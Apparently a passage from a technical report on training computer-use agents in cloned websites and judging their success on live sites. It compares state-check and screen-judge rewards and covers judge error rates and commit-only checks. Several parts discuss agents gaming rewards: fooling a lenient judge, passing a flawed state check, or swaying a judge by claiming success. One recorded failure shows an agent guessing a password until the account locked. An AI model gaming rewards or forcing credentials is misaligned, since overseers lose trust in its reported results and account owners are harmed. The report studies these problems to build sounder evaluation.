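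Cao and colleagues also credit the code reward with preventing the agent from exploiting the judge. An agent that had learned to fool the judge should show a wider gap between its success as scored by the judge and by the code than an agent that never trained against the judge. The judge passed 33 more clone tasks than the code did for the judge-rewarded agent, 34 more for the code-rewarded agent, and 37 more for the base model. The judge seems to have been lenient with all three, and there is no sign in these figures that training made the leniency worse.

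The table may also show a different problem, which is that part of what the code-rewarded agent learned applies only to clones. The base model completed about as many tasks in the clones as in the live apps (58 and 55). The difference was 9 or 10 tasks after training in clones, and 5 after training on live apps. The code-rewarded agent gained 15 tasks in the clones but only 8 in the live apps. However, the numbers are small, and a program scored the clone runs while people scored the live ones, so the pattern could easily be an accident.

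Training in clones worked about as well as training on live apps, and each training step cost at most 50 cents instead of about $240. The 95% interval for the difference between the code-rewarded agent and the one trained on live apps runs from 10 points worse to 12 points better. A team that could afford only clones would probably accept that uncertainty. Cao and colleagues also compared training on 240, 480 and 969 clones and found that more clones produced better agents, but they tested those agents only in clones.

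### Other clone-trained agents on live websites

Four other teams trained agents on synthetic websites and tested them on live ones. None compared reward sources while keeping everything else the same, and they used their checks in different ways.

Chae and colleagues sampled attempts in 97 cloned sites, kept those that passed the state checks, and fine-tuned two small models to imitate them. They did not use reinforcement learning. They tested the models on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on popular websites, after removing 80 tasks because the sites block agents.

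Awadallah and colleagues built clones of Allrecipes, Apple, GitHub and Hugging Face, four sites that appear in another live benchmark, WebVoyager. They also trained a model by imitation and tested it on the live versions of those sites.

Wu and colleagues did use reinforcement learning, but on about 16,000 single steps from their state-machine websites, so no check read a final state.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closest to the method in this report in *Agent World Model in the Wild*. They simulated the personal computers of invented people, with websites, messages and files that built up over several days. Programs compared the computer's state before and after each attempt and also read the agent's answer. Their models first imitated 100 rollouts by a stronger model, then practiced on 208 tasks with rewards from these programs.

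| Study | Model | Live test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Online-Mind2Web, 220 tasks | 13.2% | 20.5% |
| Chae and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2-3B | Online-Mind2Web, 220 tasks | 11.4% | 24.5% |
| Awadallah and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | WebVoyager, four sites | 73.4% | 83.4% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | WebVoyager, nine sites | 4.0% | 15.1% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | WebVoyager, nine sites | 5.6% | 27.4% |
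| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | Online-Mind2Web | 26.4% | 45.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Online-Mind2Web | 69.6% | 80.8% |

Every model improved, so clone training probably helps somewhat on live sites. It is less clear how much of each gain came from the state checks.

In the study by Chae and colleagues, Qwen went from 29 tasks solved to 45 and LLaMA from 25 to 54. Treated as separate samples, these gains are about 2.0 and 3.7 standard errors, so the second is the more secure. A small judge model scored the live attempts. If it erred equally often for both versions of an agent, its errors would have shrunk the measured gain rather than created one. The breakdown by difficulty shows that most of Qwen's gain came from medium tasks, where it went from 8 solved to 20 of 85. On hard tasks it fell from 5 to 3 of 43. (The percentages in this breakdown fit 185 tasks in all,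 so it seems to leave out 35.)

Chae and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on a large collection of existing agent data. LLaMA then solved 53 live tasks, one fewer than after training on the clones, while Qwen fell to 25. They suspect the collection helped LLaMA because it overlaps with the benchmark, whose websites they had excluded from their clones. These results don't show whether LLaMA needed verified rollouts or just more practice with the web.

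The percentages from Awadallah and colleagues correspond to 110 of 150 tasks solved before adding the clone data and 125 after. The gain is about 2.1 standard errors, and success rose on all four sites. This is good evidence that an agent can learn something about a particular site from a clone of it. But the comparison model had trained only on a small amount of data from unrelated sites, and the other model trained on the same data plus the clone data, so some of the improvement may come from having more data of any kind.

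The same paper's headline result is weaker evidence about clones. Its largest model completed 72.3% of Online-Mind2Web (95% interval ±3.8 points), but it learned entirely by imitation, from a mixture that was 60.0% live-web data and only 12.8% clone data. The clones probably mattered more for software the team couldn't safely use live. An earlier 7-billion-parameter model, trained only on the open web, completed 18.8% of tasks in the cloned email, calendar and similar apps, while the new 9-billion-parameter model completed 71.8%. Those are sandbox scores, though, and the two models differ in other ways.

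Wu and colleagues report the largest relative gains, but these may have little to do with knowledge of websites. Training on 8 examples gave a score of 3.9% on WebVoyager, 256 examples gave 17.6%, and all 16,253 gave 27.4%. Such a large gain from a few hundred single steps suggests the model learned the expected action format and where to click more than how to complete long tasks. Wu and colleagues also stopped each attempt after 15 actions, so the model could not complete tasks that needed more.

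The ablations by Wang and colleagues, which removed one part of the training at a time, are more informative. Without the initial imitation stage, the larger model's score on Online-Mind2Web fell from 69.6% to 66.3% after reinforcement learning, although its average over eight benchmarks rose. For the smaller model, imitation alone raised the live-site score from 26.4% to 38.5%, and the full training raised it to 45.7%. On live sites, rewards from state checks therefore seem to have added to what imitation taught rather than replaced it.

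One ablation also tested the effect of partial credit. A completed task earned 1, and an incomplete one earned up to 0.1, depending on the share of conditions met. Without partial credit, the larger model's live score was 73.4% instead of 80.8%. The difference is sizable, but it comes from comparing two training runs. The agents could also use a command line and other tools, so the result may not hold for an agent limited to screenshots and clicks.

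### Gains measured in sandboxes

Most of the other evidence comes from tests in which the researchers controlled the software. After training on *CUA-Gym*, the smaller model's score rose from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a checked version of *OSWorld*, and the larger model's rose from 62.2% to 72.6%. The gains were smaller on *WebArena*, whose sites are not among the training clones, with the smaller model rising from 40.8% to 44.5% and the larger from 54.0% to 56.0%. If the test used all 812 *WebArena* tasks, these gains are only about 1.5 and 0.8 standard errors.

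The desktop test resembles production in that the agent learns on LibreOffice, the same program people use at work, running in a virtual machine. The test leaves out the user's own setup, such as old files, unusual settings and a company login. On the web, *WebArena* shows only that skills carried over from one set of controlled sites to another. *CUA-Gym* reports single runs for its largest models and does not treat the scores as a measure of robustness in deployment.

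Chae and colleagues cloned the *WebArena* sites, trained agents only in the clones, and tested them on the originals, which stood in for real services. Their agents improved more than agents trained by an earlier method that used a judge. That method also wrote its tasks differently and practiced on the original sites, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The arrangement is still worth copying, because a trainer can read the stand-in's backend and score every attempt exactly before trying anything on a live service.

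NVIDIA (2026) published a tutorial in November in which a model learns to file customer-support requests in a browser-based test application. The original model solved 10 of 20 held-out tasks. After training, it solved those 10 and seven more, a split that chance would produce less than 2% of the time. The original model tended to find the right customer but save the request with normal priority instead of urgent, an error that is easy to catch by checking the saved record. This may be the most relevant example for a company that wants an agent for one internal workflow, but training and testing both took place in the same small application.

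### A test that could separate the rewards

The study by Cao and colleagues has nearly the right form for comparing reward sources. It has too few tasks, though, and its code reward gave partial credit while the judge's did not. A stronger version would go as follows:

1. Choose an application for which the trainer has a clone and test accounts on the live version. Prepare each test task in both, with matching contacts, files and past orders.
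2. Train copies of one model in the same clone, on the same training tasks, for the same number of rollouts. Reward half of the copies with the state check and half with the screen judge. Both rewards should be 0 or 1.
3. Repeat the training several times for each reward, with different random seeds.
4. Have every trained copy and the original model attempt the test tasks in the clone and in production. Mix up the order, so that a change to the live site affects all of them alike.
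5. Ask people who don't know which agent made an attempt to label it.
6. Decide on the main comparison, and on what to do with blocked or broken tasks, before looking at any results.

The fifth step matters because neither reward can grade the final test fairly. If the state check accepts orders whose payment failed, an agent trained on it may have learned to leave orders unpaid, and the check would count those orders as successes. A screen judge would similarly overrate the agent trained on it. Labelers can use any evidence the trainer can collect, including database records if the company owns the live software.

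The choice of tasks can decide the result of a transfer test. A state check should help most where the screen doesn't show whether the task is done, as with the failed payment behind a thank-you page. Many live benchmarks avoid such tasks because completing them would spend money or change someone's account. In their live tests, Awadallah and colleagues answered every question from the agent with the same message, which told it to continue without taking an irreversible step. This is a sensible precaution, but if the agent never places the order, the test can't show whether it would have noticed the failed payment.

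Dividing the tasks in advance into those with visible results and those with hidden results would help explain any advantage of the state check. If the advantage comes from better information, it should appear mainly in tasks with hidden results. An equal advantage in both groups would suggest that it comes from some other difference between the training runs. Tasks with hidden results need test accounts with refundable purchases or a payment method that the seller recognizes as a test.

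The tasks also need to be hard enough for a better reward to make a measurable difference. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 completed 96.6% of Online-Mind2Web without any of their training, which left almost no room for improvement. Someone training a frontier model would therefore need tasks that the model still fails about half the time.

The evaluation also needs a rule for tasks that a site blocks. Chae and colleagues dropped 80 tasks because of blocking, and Wu and colleagues kept only the nine most stable sites. Awadallah and colleagues ran the browser through a hosting service, then repeated the blocked tasks without it. Any of these approaches is reasonable for comparing two agents on the same tasks, but an estimate of how often an agent will succeed in production should count blocked tasks as failures.

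### Separating transfer from luck

Because each task exists in both places, the trainer can see which successes in the clone were lost in production. Suppose one agent attempts 200 tasks once in each:

| | Solved in production | Failed in production |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in the clone | 90 | 40 |
| Failed in the clone | 10 | 60 |

The agent succeeded 65% of the time in the clone and 50% in production. Some of the 40 tasks in the upper right are due to chance rather than the live software. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task in both places would, on average, solve a quarter of the tasks only in the clone.

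Attempting each task a second time in the clone shows how many losses to expect from chance alone. If 15 of the 130 tasks solved the first time fail the second time, about 15 of the 40 losses would have happened without a change of software. The other 25 or so need investigating.

The same counts, taken before and after training, show how much of the improvement transfers. If the trained agent completes 30 more tasks in the clone and 18 more in production, 60% of the gain has transferred. This ratio is more useful for judging a clone than the final production score, which also depends on how good the model was before training. The ratio is unstable when the gain in the clone is small. For Cao and colleagues' code-rewarded agent it would be 8 out of 15, but the uncertainty in the 8 alone makes that figure nearly meaningless.

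### How many tasks and training runs

The number of tasks depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. With a separate set of tasks for each agent, the number needed per agent is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

where δ is the true difference between the success rates p₁ and p₂. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. When both agents attempt the same tasks, the number is about

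n = 7.85 × d / δ²

where d is the share of tasks on which the two agents get different results. The table assumes that the weaker agent succeeds 42% of the time, as in the live WeChat tests, and that d is 20%.

| Difference to detect | Separate tasks, per agent | Same tasks for both agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 160 |
| 5 points | 1,550 | 630 |
| 3 points | 4,280 | 1,740 |

Testing both agents on the same tasks saves more than half of the work, but 149 tasks are still barely enough to detect a difference of 10 points. If the true difference between code and judge rewards were as small as the one Cao and colleagues observed, detecting it with separate tasks would take about 85,000 tasks per agent, and the difference would be too small to matter when choosing between the two rewards.

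Repeating each task reduces uncertainty less than adding new tasks, because some tasks are hard for an agent every time. Awadallah and colleagues ran their 9-billion-parameter model three times on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web and report an interval of ±4.3 points. The interval would have been about ±3.1 points if all 900 attempts had been independent, and about ±5.5 points with a single run.

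Adding tasks does not reduce the variation between training runs. Two runs with the same reward but different random seeds will produce agents of different ability. If the standard deviation of that ability is 2 points, a comparison of one run of each kind has a standard error of at least 2.8 points, however many tasks the agents attempt. With five runs of each kind, the variation between runs contributes only 1.3 points to the standard error. Five runs of each kind and 630 shared tasks should be enough to detect a difference of about 6 points. The standard deviation of 2 points is an assumption, and a trainer should replace it with an estimate from a few pilot runs.

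Such a test is affordable for a small model. Ten trained agents and the original would make about 6,900 live attempts at 630 tasks. Cao and colleagues report about 14 minutes per live attempt and $0.17 a minute for a rented phone, so the phones would cost about $16,000. If a person needs three minutes to label an attempt, labeling them all once would take about 350 hours. For a large model, the ten training runs would account for most of the cost, so it is probably sensible to compare the rewards on a smaller model first.

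### Sorting the failures by cause

To work out what to change in training, someone has to go through the tasks that the agent solved in the clone but failed in production, and find where each live attempt first went wrong. The trainer can't identify these errors from the production score alone.

Recordings from Amazon AGI Lab show some of what agents will encounter in production. *From RL to IRL* (Mishra, 2026) presents them as typical traps from early training runs. In one, the agent had to submit an expense. It entered the right amount and clicked the button, but its session had expired and a sign-in page appeared. The agent didn't know the password, so it guessed until the site locked the account. In another, an advert contained a button that looked like the real submit button. The agent clicked it, arrived on a different website and began filling in personal details. The recordings don't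 show how common such failures are.

These failures call for different repairs, so the labels should distinguish at least the following causes:

| Cause | What the recording shows | How to reproduce it in the clone |
|---|---|---|
| Login | A sign-in page interrupts the task | End the session halfway through |
| Latency | The agent acts before the page has loaded | Add random delays |
| Pop-ups and adverts | A click lands on something unrelated to the task | Add dialogs and lookalike buttons |
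| Changed layout | The agent looks for a control where the clone had it | Move or rename controls |
| Blocking | The site shows a CAPTCHA or refuses access | Leave it out, but report the number |
| Ordinary mistake | The agent misreads the task or picks the wrong item | No change needed |

Two people should label the causes independently, since one failure can fit several rows. For instance, a slow page may hide a pop-up, which the agent then clicks. Reproducing the suspected cause in the clone can settle which label is right. If the agent succeeds in the ordinary clone but fails when pages take three seconds to load, latency is enough to explain the failure. If it still succeeds, the labelers should reconsider the cause.

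The login test needs a user the agent can hand control to. In a later recording from Mishra, the agent recognized the sign-in page and stopped. A simulated user entered the password, and the agent found the expense form again and continued. A test without such a user would count this agent as a failure even though it was right to stop, or would reward an agent that guessed the password correctly.

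Once a cause is confirmed, the trainer can add the disturbance to training. Mishra recommends including slow loads, shifting layouts, pop-ups and stale tabs, and letting the agent deal with errors that a training system would normally hide by resetting the environment. This makes sense for errors a user would also see, such as a page that fails to load. But if the trainer's own virtual machine crashes, the agent has nothing to respond to, and the trainer should discard that rollout.

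Testing the retrained agent requires a new set of live tasks. The trainer built the clone's disturbances around the old failures, so success on the same tasks would be little evidence that the agent can handle the next website redesign.

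## Judging success where the backend cannot be read

On someone else's live website, the agent can click and type as it did in the clone, but the reward program can no longer query the orders table. Developers may still want to train the agent there, select good rollouts for imitation, or measure how often it succeeds. For each of these, they need another way to tell whether an order went through.

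### What the trainer can still read

A company that trains an agent for its own staff owns the production database and can keep using its state check. The main change is that other people also use the software, so a state diff has to cover only the records in the agent's test account. A company that rents its business software usually can't query the vendor's database, but its account may come with an API or export function that shows the same records.

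A trainer who cannot read a site's backend has to judge success from what a customer can see. Awadallah and colleagues use database diffs for training data from their cloned sites and a model's judgment for data from live sites. On live sites, the agent that produces their examples may not create accounts or post messages. When it asks the simulated user a question, a language model first checks whether an answer could lead to a login, a purchase or another real-world effect, and drops the rollout if so. These rules protect the websites, but they also make live rollouts rarely end in a hidden change such as a failed payment, so the judge mostly handles tasks whose results appear on screen.

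### Scoring against a rubric

The live-site judge in that work is the Universal Verifier, which *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes in detail. It works roughly as follows:

1. A language model writes a list of criteria from the instruction alone, each worth some points. It doesn't see the rollout yet, because it would otherwise tend to write criteria that fit what the agent did.
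2. The model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and keeps the most relevant few for each.
3. It scores the criteria from the list of actions, then again with the screenshots, which can contradict the agent's claims.
4. It looks for side effects, such as an extra item in the cart.
5. It returns a process score, which is the share of available points earned, and a separate yes-or-no verdict on the outcome.

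An agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall can get a full process score but a failing outcome verdict. Awadallah and colleagues keep live rollouts with a process score of at least 0.8, so the agent may not have achieved what the user wanted in some of their examples. This filter is reasonable for imitation, since the agent's actions were sound, but a reward for completing tasks should use the outcome verdict.

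The verifier has a low false-positive rate of 1–8% but a false-negative rate of 31–32%. Even with few false positives, a large share of its passes can be wrong when most rollouts fail. In one test on 106 live-web rollouts, the published figures imply that only about 17 succeeded. The verifier passed about 12 of those and about 7 of the 89 failures, so more than a third of its passes were wrong.

It agreed with the human labels (κ = 0.58) about as well as two people agreed with each other (0.53 to 0.57). But the people also judged from a recording, so they would probably have missed the same hidden failures.

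### Looking for more evidence

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *SeekJudge* that a judge became less accurate when it was shown other screenshots from the same rollout along with the decisive one. Their system uses one 9-billion-parameter model in four roles. Two roles record in text what the agent clicked and what changed at each step. A third reads this timeline and, if it needs more evidence, asks the fourth about one screenshot at a time, for up to eight rounds.

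On 278 deliberately hard tasks, 69% of the rollouts that SeekJudge passed were real successes, and it passed 81% of the real successes. A human expert scored 80% and 84% on the same two measures. SeekJudge was much worse at judging individual steps. It found only a third of the wrong steps, and more than half of the steps it flagged were fine.

Wan and colleagues also used SeekJudge as the reward in place of *OSWorld*'s official checks, keeping the rest of the training the same. They trained two models on three groups of tasks and scored every agent with the official checks. Agents trained with SeekJudge completed 29.8% of the test tasks on average, compared with 26.5% for agents trained with the official checks. The difference of 3.3 points has a standard error of 1.15 points.

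This seriously challenges the assumption that a state check always makes the better reward. Agents trained with the official checks did better on the training tasks (56.2% against 48.9% for one of the models), so they may have learned quirks of particular checks that didn't help elsewhere. *OSWorld*'s checks also reject some valid solutions. SeekJudge had the advantage of giving graded scores, but a pass-or-fail version still beat the checks, 35.9% to 30.4%, in the one group where Wan and colleagues tried it. Each group had only 12 to 24 training tasks, though, all run in a sandbox.

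SeekJudge can search only what the agent displayed. In *Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead have a second agent operate the application after the first has finished. If the task was to add notes to every slide of a presentation, the second agent looks for a slide without notes and stops when it finds one. On a shopping site, such an agent could open the order history.

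This judge was trained on *OSWorld*, using verdicts from the benchmark's checks as the correct answers. Privileged access in the sandbox helped build a judge that can work without such access. However, inspecting an application can change it, such as by marking a message as read. On a live account, the inspecting agent also needs to be logged in, and it could make mistakes of its own.

### Learning from recordings and from single steps

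Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, trained a judge on 53,000 examples, each with an instruction, a sequence of screenshots and a label. About 23,000 rollouts came from 30 agents on *OSWorld*, and *OSWorld*'s checks provided their labels. The other sources mostly contain successful demonstrations, so the team had to create failures. They showed a language model part of a successful recording and had it write a different instruction, plausible in the same application, that the recording did not fulfill.

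The resulting 8-billion-parameter model was 84.7% accurate and passed 87.7% of real successes, compared with 75.0% and 66.5% for GPT-5.2. The 8-billion-parameter model doesn't receive the agent's reasoning or its list of actions, so an agent can't sway it by claiming success in either. But the artificial failures are recordings of some other task done competently, so they may not teach the model to recognize when an agent did nearly everything right but forgot to save.

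*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) judges individual steps instead of the outcome. The current policy works on live websites and records the situations it meets. For each situation, it then proposes several next actions without executing them. A process reward model receives the screenshot with the proposed click marked on it, and gives 1 if the action seems to advance the task and 0 if not. GRPO compares the proposals with one another.

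This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success on WebVoyager from 27.5% to 42.4% and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 25.6% to 43.2%, as judged by GPT-5. Rewarding the models for matching the actions in successful rollouts reached 34.7% and 33.8%, respectively. On Online-Mind2Web, the two methods scored within about two points of each other.

The judge's strictness had little effect in a controlled comparison, probably because GRPO only uses reward differences within a group. Agents trained with a process reward model that approved about half of the proposals scored 36.8%, and those trained with one that approved more than 70% scored 36.6%. The judge evaluates each action without its outcome, so it would approve a click on the order button whether or not the payment later failed.

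### How accurate the judges are

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 general-purpose models as judges on 1,019 new rollouts from websites, phones, Windows and Linux. Three people labeled each rollout, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The test also has a hard set of 284 rollouts, most of which the labelers had disagreed on. The table shows how often four judges, including one that the team trained to judge rollouts, made each kind of error.

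| Judge | False positives, all | False negatives, all | False positives, hard set | False negatives, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.2% | 4.3% | 50.0% | 18.6% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B (trained judge) | 13.8% | 15.0% | 39.9% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 0.2% | 98.5% | 1.2% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge, at 89.7% on the full set and 69.7% on the hard set. About 70% of the rollouts in the hard set were failures, so a judge that marked every rollout as a failure would have scored about the same there. Stronger models have appeared since this test in July 2026, so the best judge today is probably more accurate.

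Overall, the judges wrongly passed failures three times as often as they wrongly failed successes, probably because they rely on the agent's own account. Removing the text of its reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while varying the number or choice of screenshots changed only 5–7%. A majority vote of the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best alone, because they tend to make mistakes on the same rollouts.

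Cost is another obstacle. Judging the full set once with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100, or 10 cents a rollout. At that price, judging the rollouts for one update would cost about $200 with 2,048 rollouts per update, as in *CUA-Gym*. The two OS-Shepherd models are 30 to 60 times cheaper than the leading judges. On the hard tasks from Wan and colleagues, the smaller model did somewhat worse than SeekJudge.

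### Correcting the reward for known errors

If a judge makes mistakes at known rates, a trainer can adjust its rewards so that they are right on average. Sumyk and Kosovan do this with the formula

r̂ = (r̃ − f) / (1 − f − m)

where r̃ is the judge's verdict (0 or 1), f its false-positive rate and m its false-negative rate. The denominator is the average reward gap between successes and failures, which must be positive. Subtracting f moves the average for failures to 0, and dividing by the gap moves the average for successes to 1.

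If the judge passes 20% of failed rollouts (f) and fails 10% of successful ones (m), the correction turns a pass into a reward of 1.14 and a fail into −0.29. A failed rollout then earns 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 on average, which is 0 apart from rounding. Individual rewards are still wrong as often as before, and the correction makes them very large if the judge is poor. The published figures for Linux imply f of about 25% and m of about 52%, so a pass becomes 3.3 and a fail −1.1.

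To estimate the judge's error rates, Sumyk and Kosovan wrote 60 tasks for each of 42 applications on each of three operating systems. They kept a third of these tasks out of training, labeled the outcomes of rollouts on them, and counted the judge's errors separately for each operating system. For each operating system, the table shows success rates on a benchmark when they trained a separate agent for that system.

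| Benchmark | Untrained | Raw judge reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| *OSWorld* (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

Agents trained with the corrected reward scored an average of 12.6 points higher than the untrained model and 5.1 higher than agents trained with the raw reward. When a single agent was trained for all three systems, the correction added only 1.6 points. The results include no measure of variation between training runs.

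It is also unclear why the correction should help this much. It subtracts one constant from the reward and divides by another, and GRPO's normalization would cancel both, leaving the advantages unchanged. Sumyk and Kosovan used Proximal Policy Optimization, an older algorithm with a critic, in which the size of the rewards can affect how stably the agent learns. They acknowledge that even there, such a change makes no difference in expectation. The gain may therefore come more from the scale of the rewards, or from chance, than from removing the judge's errors.

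The formula is more clearly useful for measuring success. If a judge passes a share q of all rollouts, the estimated true success rate is (q − f) / (1 − f − m).

### Taking the error rates from clones

A trainer with clones can estimate f and m without labeling thousands of rollouts by hand, by running the screen judge on rollouts that a state check has already scored. Suppose 1,000 clone rollouts give these results:

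| State check's verdict | Rollouts | Passed by the judge | Judge's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 400 | 360 | m = 10% |
| Failure | 600 | 60 | f = 10% |

The judge then passes 42% of rollouts on the live site. The estimated success rate there is (0.42 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 40%.

This assumes the state check is right. If 30 of the 60 disputed passes were correct results that the check rejected, f would be only about 5%. Checking the disagreements by hand would show whether this had happened.

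A bigger problem is that the judge may make more errors on the live site than in the clone. If f is 30% and m is 15% on the live site, the true success rate is (0.42 − 0.30) / 0.55, or 22%. In training, the correction based on the clone would then give failed live rollouts an average reward of 0.25 instead of 0.

A shift of this size is plausible because clones leave out many of the faults that cause a judge to err. The judge that Wang, Lu and colleagues trained on *OSWorld* agreed with the official checks on 82.0% of rollouts there, but on 77.5% in a phone benchmark and 62.8% in a set of hard web tasks. In *OSReward*, the best judge's false-positive rate nearly tripled between the full set and the hard set. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that the rates may change during training, and suggest estimating them separately for each type of task.

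Adding realistic faults to the clone should bring the error rates measured there closer to the live ones. The trainer should still label some live rollouts, using screenshots and the test account's order histories and payment records. With 200 failed live rollouts, the trainer could estimate a false-positive rate near 30% to within about 6 percentage points.

### Checking only the steps that commit a change

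Some trainers and operators have a judge inspect every action and stop the agent when something looks wrong. Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, argues that this stops too many good runs. If each check has a false-alarm rate ε and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

At a false-alarm rate of 2% per check, checking all 50 steps of a correct run would stop it 64% of the time. But most steps only navigate. If just two steps commit a change, for example by saving a record or placing an order, checking only those two would stop the run 4% of the time. If a reward program fails any rollout with an alarm, these percentages are its false-negative rates.

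Abrich also argues that skipping the other steps loses nothing, since every lasting error has to pass through a commit. This works only if the program detects every commit, which is hard in software that saves automatically. An agent that never places the order makes no commit, so the program also needs a check at the end. False alarms are also unlikely to be fully independent. If an unusual color scheme triggers all of them together, 50 checks could stop as few as 2% of good runs.

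At each commit, Abrich's program first confirms that names and amounts match the instruction, then looks for evidence that the change took effect. It can examine the next screen, reopen the saved record, read the record from a separate session, or use a database or API connection if the application offers one.

Two experiments compare checking every step with checking only commits. On 120 recorded *OSWorld* rollouts, step checks raised a false alarm in all 63 correct rollouts, and commit checks did in 38% of them. Adjusting the commit checker to each application's normal appearance reduced this to 17.5%, but the adjusted version caught only 26% of the 57 failures. On eight tasks in a shop's administration software, commit checks left one silent error (a failed run reported as a success) and step checks left three. Commit checks also used about a fifth as many model calls. The agent completed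 none of the eight tasks under either method, so the benefit was only in stopping failed runs.

Other tests compare the whole program with an unprotected agent. A verified completion is a correct run that the program also accepted.

| Test | Runs | Silent errors, without → with | Verified completions, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health administration, selected tasks | 52 | 61.5% → 1.9% | 38.5% → 11.5% |
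| Health administration, all tasks | 135 | 32.6% → 17.8% | 6.7% → 3.7% |
| Desktop safety tasks | 20 | 35.0% → 5.0% | 60.0% → 60.0% |
| Business software | 16 | 31.3% → 0% | 68.8% → 81.3% |

In the health tests, the program prevented errors partly by rejecting runs, including many correct ones. The gains in business software are too small to rule out chance. Abrich runs the company that sells the program, and has withdrawn an earlier claim that it prevents duplicate records after a crash. In the test behind that claim, the unprotected agent couldn't read the text on the page. When it could, it made no duplicates in 32 runs.

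Abrich designed the program to supervise working agents, but a trainer could use the same idea for rewards. In the printer-paper task, the reward program would wait for the agent to click the order button, then open the test account's order history in a second session and look for one paid order for two boxes. This takes one lookup instead of 50 judgments, and the agent can't influence the result through what it writes or leaves on its own screen. If the shop lists orders before their payments clear, the program would have to check again later. Waiting may be too slow for reinforcement learning, but the later checks could still show how often the immediate ones were wrong.
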